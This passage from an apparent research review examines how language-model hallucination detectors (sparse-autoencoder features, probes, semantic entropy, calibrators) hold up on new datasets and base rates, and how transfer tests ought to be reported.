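Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *HalluSAE*. They trained a detector for Gemma 2 9B on short factual questions from HaluEval and tested it on TriviaQA, without training it on any TriviaQA examples.

The method starts with the features of sparse autoencoders. It computes how far each answer's features lie from the average for correct answers, and selects the range of layers where this distance grows fastest for hallucinations, here layers 23 to 35. Within that range, feature i gets the score

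C_i = s_i d_i · (u_wrong − u_correct),

where s_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors that the model uses to compute logits for the wrong and correct answer tokens. A high score means that the feature raises the logit of the wrong token relative to the correct one. The 100 highest-scoring features become the inputs to a logistic regression. The paper describes the detector both as giving a warning before the answer and as judging a prompt with a candidate answer, so how much of the answer it uses is unclear.

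Chen and colleagues also tested other detectors on the same data. In their tests, HaloScope is a small neural network that reads six layers, and SAPLMA is a linear probe. The last three methods in the table don't train on graded answers.

| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 | −0.124 |
| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 | −0.054 |
| SAPLMA | 0.791 | 0.643 | −0.148 |
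| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 | +0.091 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.549 | 0.709 | +0.160 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.638 | 0.635 | −0.003 |

All three trained detectors get worse on TriviaQA, while two of the untrained methods improve and the third hardly changes. So TriviaQA is probably not harder to rank, and the trained detectors must have lost an advantage specific to HaluEval. SAPLMA falls behind semantic entropy, which it beat by 0.164 on HaluEval. HalluSAE and HaloScope still beat every untrained method, so training on one factual dataset can help on another.

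HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrinks from 0.085 on HaluEval to 0.015 on TriviaQA, so a better score on familiar data is a poor guide to the score on new data. Chen and colleagues give two figures for the main transfer result, 0.804 in the results table and 0.840 in a later comparison with randomly chosen features.

The test is fairly easy. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers, removed ambiguous cases and used the same grading procedure in each. The test is more like transferring the trivia direction to cities and birth years than moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD.

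### Fabricated details in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false details, but a question-only detector gives one score to the whole answer. If a biography includes five real places and five invented ones, all ten get the same score, so the AUROC within that biography is 0.5. More training on questions cannot fix this, because a detector needs to see the answer to score each detail separately.

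In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find individual false details while the model writes. They wrote prompts asking for long answers full of specific facts, such as biographies, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other entities in each answer and searched the web to check them. They treated an entity as hallucinated if the search didn't support it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

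The probe computes a probability for each token from its hidden state, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Using the maximum helps when only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A second version, called a LoRA probe, also trains a small number of additional weights inside the language model.

The researchers trained on long answers and some TriviaQA questions, so only HealthBench's medical prompts and the MATH problems test transfer to new datasets. LongFact is the main source of test prompts similar to those in training. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, in that order.

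| Method | LongFact | HealthBench, held out | MATH, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.845 / 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.896 / 0.906 | 0.885 / 0.875 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.852 / 0.793 |

The probes do at least as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, while semantic entropy does worse. This is the strongest result for a trained detector on new data in any of these studies. But the two datasets differ more in subject than in task, since both have long answers and the same automatic procedure labels the entities. If Claude's searches tend to miss obscure but real people, a probe that learned to flag obscure names would score higher on both datasets for doing so.

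The result on MATH is more surprising, because the problems contain few entities and Obeso and colleagues did not train their probe on any of them. They score each solution by its highest token score, which may help the probe because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and longer solutions have more tokens that could score high. The trivia direction was near chance on GSM8K's word problems, but the models there had to answer immediately, so the two results differ in the evidence available to the detector, the training data and how the models solved the problems. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, does about as well as the linear probe for the smaller model, so errors on MATH may be relatively easy to detect after the model has answered.

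Obeso and colleagues also tested transfer between short and long answers. Linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of short-answer probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, even with more training examples. Long answers contain many kinds of entity in varied contexts, so this asymmetry fits the earlier evidence that varied training data transfers better. It also means that trivia datasets, though easier to label, cannot fully replace labelled long answers.

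### Transfer between models is a different test

The same study found that probes carried over well to text from other models. The researchers trained a LoRA probe on each of five models, then gave each model text that another had written. AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own text. A probe on Mistral Small 24B also did about equally well whether it was trained on answers from Mistral or from Llama 3.1 8B.

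These results provide little evidence about whether a detector will work on new questions, because the prompts always came from the same collections. A probe could transfer perfectly between models by learning that a certain style of legal citation is often invented, and still fail on medical answers.

They also differ from the transfer between models in the question-only studies, where a detector can use only shared difficulty or shared knowledge. A model that reads finished text can compare the claims with information it has stored, whether or not it wrote them. Obeso and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all probes did better on text from smaller models, whose mistakes a larger model may recognise. However, the larger models' probes also had more trainable weights, which could explain part of their advantage.

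### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

The detectors so far learn from graded answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, needs neither grades nor training, so it can't learn the quirks of one dataset's grading, such as rejecting "mathematics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. But it requires the model to answer each question several times.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a logistic regression to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state, so the detector doesn't need several sampled answers for each new question. For each training question, the researchers sample answers, compute their semantic entropy and label it high or low. The probe then estimates the probability that a new question has high entropy. The version that reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer is a question-only detector, although its training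 labels come from sampled answers.

The paper argues that these probes are preferable to probes that predict correctness. There are good reasons to expect them to do better on new datasets. Their target is defined the same way for every dataset, while rules for grading answers vary. The target also describes the model's own behaviour, so an incomplete reference answer can't make it wrong. Most importantly, someone with ungraded questions from a new source could sample answers to them and train a new probe, instead of relying on one trained on other datasets.

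But a probe trained to predict entropy can still rely on topic. If a model's answers vary a lot on Olympic medals and little on cities, the probe can predict entropy by recognising medal questions. Entropy also misses misconceptions that the model repeats consistently, and it is high when the model alternates between two correct answers, such as "physics" and "mathematics" for Bernoulli's field.

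*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of probe and 14 other methods on 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Both probes read hidden states from the answer. The researchers split each dataset into its own training, validation and test sets, so the results measure performance on familiar data, not transfer. The table gives average AUROCs on the question-answering datasets.

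| Model | Semantic entropy, from samples | Probe trained on semantic entropy | SAPLMA, trained on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.648 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.740 |

Training on correctness works at least as well for every model, and much better for two of them. This is expected on familiar data, where a detector can use anything that predicts the grades, including the grader's mistakes. SAPLMA is also a different kind of classifier, so the last two columns differ in more than the training target.

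More surprisingly, the probe beats the entropy it learns to predict on three of the four models. Li and colleagues used only five samples per question, which gives a rough estimate of entropy. A probe trained on many such estimates may average out some of their noise. It may also pick up signs of an error in the answer that the entropy of the samples doesn't capture.

The benchmark also shows that comparing detectors across papers can be misleading. HaloScope averages between 0.566 and 0.609 on these question-answering datasets, far below the 0.844 and 0.789 it scored in Chen and colleagues' tests.

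### Separating evidence, target and dataset

Detectors that see the answer also transfer poorly. Measuring how much the answer helps on new data requires comparing the same detector with and without it. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests on held-out datasets, adding the answer raised the lowest and highest AUROCs by only 0.03 to 0.05.

A change of dataset can matter much more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it lowered the trained detectors' scores by between 0.05 and 0.15, even though both datasets consisted of short factual questions. Scores fell by an average of 0.22 between the more varied tasks in Vaddi and Vaddi's tests. Obeso and colleagues' probes did no worse on HealthBench, where the subject changed but the form of the answers and the labelling stayed the same. For short answers, then, the similarity of the new data to the training data seems to matter more than whether the detector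 sees the answer. For long answers, a detector must see the text to locate the false parts.

The effect of the training target is harder to isolate. Semantic entropy did worse than SAPLMA on HaluEval but better on TriviaQA. However, it requires no training and uses several answers, so the two methods differ in more than their target. A clean comparison would use four probes of the same design, two applied at the end of the question and two at the end of the answer. In each pair, one probe would be trained to predict entropy and the other correctness. All four would be trained on one dataset and tested on another. If the question-only entropy probe ranked errors in the second dataset better than the correctness probe with access to the answer, the choice of target would matter more than that access.

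## What dependence on the domain means for using these detectors

In a new domain, a detector may rank questions by risk less well, its threshold for flagging them may need to change, and the base rate of hallucinations may be different. AUROC measures only the ranking, but all three affect how many flags are correct and how many errors the detector misses.

### The same detector at three base rates

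Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in every domain. Its AUROC, computed from its flags alone, is then 0.70 in every domain. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 93% wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table applies this detector to 2,000 answers at each of these error rates.

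| Dataset | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 1,860 | 1,302 | 42 | 97% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 1,480 | 1,036 | 156 | 87% | 55% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 35 | 585 | 6% | 1% |

If π is the base rate, the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are

(0.7 / 0.3) × π / (1 − π).

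A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an error by 7/3 in any domain, so the risk that a flagged answer is wrong depends on the base rate. Many of the studies described earlier balance right and wrong answers, which sets π to one half. A detector that is well calibrated on such data gives a flagged answer a 70% risk of error, but on ARC-Challenge the actual risk would be 6%. If only the base rate has changed, one can correct the scores by estimating the new base rate.

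The 2.5% comes from five errors in 200 answers, all by one model. The other three models made none. That is surprising for such small models on the harder part of a science test, so the automatic grader may have accepted some wrong answers. The arithmetic holds for any domain where errors are that rare.

Cherif also tested whether thresholds for six output-based detectors carry over to other datasets. Thresholds set on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. These scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge. Even on TruthfulQA, the thresholds scored 0.85, compared with 0.96 for flagging everything. Cherif's advice to set a separate threshold for each domain is still sound, because no single threshold would suit hallucination rates that differ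 by a factor of 37.

### How many questions a system can answer

In an early study of the problem, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD to find answers in passages, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The system could decline to answer, and they measured how many questions it could answer while keeping its accuracy on those questions at a fixed level.

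The simplest rule is to answer when the model's probability for its best answer is above a threshold, but the right threshold depends on where the questions come from. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and only 45% of the time on the other datasets, so a threshold that suits SQuAD lets through too many errors on the others. This difference also worsens the ranking of mixed questions, even if the ranking within each source is good. When all the questions came from one source, the model's own probability worked about as well as the more elaborate method.

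That method was an output-based calibrator, a classifier that used the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage to predict whether the model's answer was right. Kamath and colleagues trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on equal numbers of examples from SQuAD and a second dataset, which was never the one they tested on. The results are averages over all 20 pairings.

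| Basis for answering | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the best calibrator closed about 29% of the gap between the model's own probability and a perfect ranking. Most of that gain came from using any calibrator, and adding a second dataset contributed 2.4 points. The second dataset helped more when it resembled the new data. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

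The figures in the table are based on the best threshold for each test set, which someone deploying the system wouldn't know without graded answers from the new source.

### Recalibrating with a few graded answers

Thresholds can fail by being too cautious. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses graded examples to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a set limit, provided that new questions come from the same source. In the standard form of this method, if k of n graded examples would be answered wrongly, the threshold must satisfy

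(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With α at 5%, this takes at least 19 examples even if none of them is wrong. When the researchers took a threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, two of the models could answer no questions at all, although both datasets are multiple-choice.

The same happened between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, no matter how many TriviaQA examples were added. The paper concludes that thresholds can't transfer between open-domain datasets. But since even graded examples from TriviaQA didn't help, the uncertainty score may have been too weak to meet the limit on that dataset.

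A new threshold also can't fix a bad ranking. According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers captures nearly all of the signal within a dataset. But when the directions of this difference were compared across datasets, their cosine similarity never exceeded 0.154 in absolute value. That maximum is well above the 0.013 expected for random directions, so the directions may share something. Still, a new threshold only moves the cutoff along a direction, and that direction may be wrong for the new data.

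Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, adjust both. Their method, AdaST, takes detectors already trained on several source datasets, trains another on a few graded questions from the new domain, and combines them:

score(h) = b + Σ_s w_s ψ_s(h).

Here ψ_s is the score from detector s, rescaled to a common mean and spread on the new domain's answers. The weights w_s are nonnegative and add up to 1. Changing them changes the ranking, and changing b moves the threshold. The detector trained on the new domain would seem more accurate than it is on its own training questions, so the weights are based on scores for questions withheld from its training.

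The experiments covered six question-answering datasets and five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with each dataset in turn treated as the new domain. With 25 graded questions from the new domain, adding the source detectors improved AUROC by 6.8% over training on those questions alone. With 50, the average AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.817. The source detectors received most of the weight at first, and the new domain's own detector received more as its training set grew. Some competing detectors had similar AUROCs but lower F1 scores averaged over right and wrong answers, another sign that a detector can rank well but have a poor threshold.

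Using 25 questions still required grading 375 answers, because the researchers wrote each question in three ways and sampled five answers to each version. The detectors use the hidden state at the end of each answer and learn from the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same question. A question-only detector gets the same hidden state for all five answers to one version, so it can't learn from that contrast in the same way, though it could use the same weighting scheme.

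By comparison, *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector that reads only text, without reusing detectors from other domains. Its F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 examples and 0.70 with 5,300. The two studies used different data and measures, but they suggest that reusing existing detectors can save a lot of grading.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) adapted a detector to a new domain without new hallucination labels, by training the language model further on correct text from that domain. For Gemma 2 9B, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 on one dataset. This detector detects statements that contradict the supplied text, not gaps in the model's knowledge. The method also still requires someone to know that the new text is correct.

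Where errors are rare, a few dozen graded questions may be too few to test a detector. If 2.5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 25 questions with one answer each has a 53% chance of containing no errors (0.975²⁵ ≈ 0.53). It takes 119 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and far more to estimate what share of errors the detector catches.

### What a false alarm costs

Let p be the probability that the model's answer would be wrong. Suppose that intervening gains G if the answer would have been wrong and loses L if it would have been right. Intervening is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or

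p > L / (G + L).

Retrieving documents wastes a little time and money when the model would have been right anyway. If G is 30 times L, retrieval is worthwhile when the risk of a wrong answer is above about 3%. On ARC-Challenge, the imagined detector would then be useful even though 94% of its flags are false alarms, because the threshold falls between the risk for flagged answers (6%) and the risk for unflagged ones (1%). On TruthfulQA, retrieval would be worthwhile for every question, since even the unflagged answers are wrong 85% of the time.

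Abstaining does more harm, because the user loses the answer when it is right. If that loss is as large as the gain from withholding a wrong answer, the cutoff is 50%. The best policy is then to answer every question on ARC-Challenge and none on the other two datasets, so the detector changes no decisions, even though its AUROC is 0.70 on each.

Passing a question to a larger model falls between these cases. It helps only if the larger model gets the question right, and much of what question-only detectors pick up seems to be questions being hard for models in general. The larger model may therefore also tend to fail on the questions they flag. A better detector for this purpose would predict when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right.

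Altering the model's hidden state before it answers carries a different risk, because it could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheckmate*, combined this with a question-only detector, a small neural network that reads the hidden states for the question. When it gives the coming answer a 30% chance or less of being right, a second network computes a vector g(h) and adds it to the hidden state h at the question's last token:

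h_new = h + g(h).

They trained the second network to move the states behind wrong answers towards the model's state after reading the question and its correct answer, and to leave the other states unchanged.

GPT-4o then compared the answers with and without the change on Natural Questions. On average, the altered model's win rate was 34.4 percentage points higher. The paper describes its output as "34.4% more factual", but this doesn't mean it made 34.4% fewer errors. The researchers used GPT-4o because exact matching with the reference missed partial improvements, such as changing "2025" to "May" when the answer was May 2024. A user might not count that as a correction. Detection and alteration together added only about 1.2% to the running time.

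They trained the second network and reported results on the same two datasets, Natural Questions and a medical dataset, so the results don't show whether the alteration works elsewhere. Adding AdaST's directions to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states had a smaller effect, lowering the share of hallucinated answers from 67.8% to 64.6% and raising accuracy from 27.2% to 30.0%. Vaddi and Vaddi advise using a separate set of neurons for each domain when changing a model's internal activity to reduce hallucinations. This use needs the most testing on new data because a mistaken flag changes the answer, whereas in a system that retrieves documents it causes an unnecessary search.

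### When a topic shortcut is good enough

A detector that only recognises the topic can still be useful when the topics are known and the error rate within each stays the same. In the earlier example of medals (80% wrong) and cities (20% wrong), searching the web only for medal questions covers 80% of the errors with half the searches. This rule still makes sense if users later ask more city questions, because the error rate within each topic hasn't changed. The rule needs new graded answers if someone replaces the model or adds questions about birth years.

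Passage length played a similar role in Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. Length differs a lot between datasets, and removing it reduced the share of questions the calibrator could answer at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages also contain more possible wrong answers, so length may be useful for more than identifying the dataset. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest a router that identifies the domain and chooses a detector trained for it.

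Cherif proposes a router that uses the domain and other features to choose among three detectors, and estimates its AUROC at 0.634, compared with 0.688 for always using the best detector. The router would reduce the average number of extra model runs from five to about three. However, 0.634 is the average of the three detectors' overall AUROCs, weighted by the share of questions sent to each, so it doesn't measure how well the router would work.

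A topic shortcut is misleading when researchers present its score as evidence that a model knows its own limits. Alnuhait and colleagues argue that their detector responds to the model's hidden states rather than to the difficulty of the question. As a control, they trained it on Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before the model combines them. Accuracy on medical questions was 52.3%, compared with 72.9% with hidden states. But word embeddings are a weak summary of a question. The text encoder that Seo and colleagues used to calculate AQE predicted errors much better than chance on their datasets.

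The detector's accuracy on MMLU before the model answers also looks suspiciously high, at over 90% for most models. The researchers turned these multiple-choice questions into open ones and required an exact match. If the models didn't see the options, they were unlikely to correctly answer a question such as "Which of the following is true?", and a detector could learn to recognise that wording. For Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on three datasets together scored only 69.1% on MMLU, compared with 91.9% for one trained on MMLU alone, so much of the original accuracy probably depended on cues specific to that dataset.

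### What a test should report

A test of transfer should give a separate result for each held-out dataset, because an average can hide a complete failure. The trivia direction did well on cities but was near chance on GSM8K, and someone with mathematical questions needs to know the second result. Separate results also show when the ranking is reversed. Three of the six detectors in *HalluScan* tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores. After the reversal, one of them had an overall AUROC of 0.454, so it would have done better on the combined data with its original scores.

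Each result needs a text-only baseline, trained on the same examples and tested on the same held-out dataset, to show how much of the result the question's wording could explain. The baseline should be a good text encoder, since a weak one makes any probe look better.

AUROC should also be calculated within each domain and separately for each model. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising which domain or model an answer comes from, when their error rates differ. On ARC-Challenge, a method that compares several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.932 over all four of Cherif's models. But all five errors came from SmolLM2 1.7B, and the AUROC for that model alone was 0.778. The 0.932 partly reflects how SmolLM2's answers differ from the other models' answers, and the 0.778 is based on only five errors.

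Someone should check a sample of the labels by hand, especially where the detector and the grader disagree. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that the grader had marked wrong on TriviaQA, and found that 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the reference. On HotpotQA, the share was 34%. Grading mistakes like these can lower a good detector's score, or raise the score of one that has learned to predict the grader's mistakes.

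Researchers should fix the threshold before they see any answers from the new dataset, then report what share of wrong answers the detector catches and what share of right answers it flags. They should then recalibrate with a stated number of graded questions, such as 25 or 100, and report both shares again on the remaining questions. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection research, also recommends reporting where the training labels came from and how the threshold was set, since detectors that need more labels often do better on familiar data but are harder to move to new datasets. The two shares are more useful to users than accuracy or F1, because users who know their own base rate of wrong answers can calculate how many flags would be correct.
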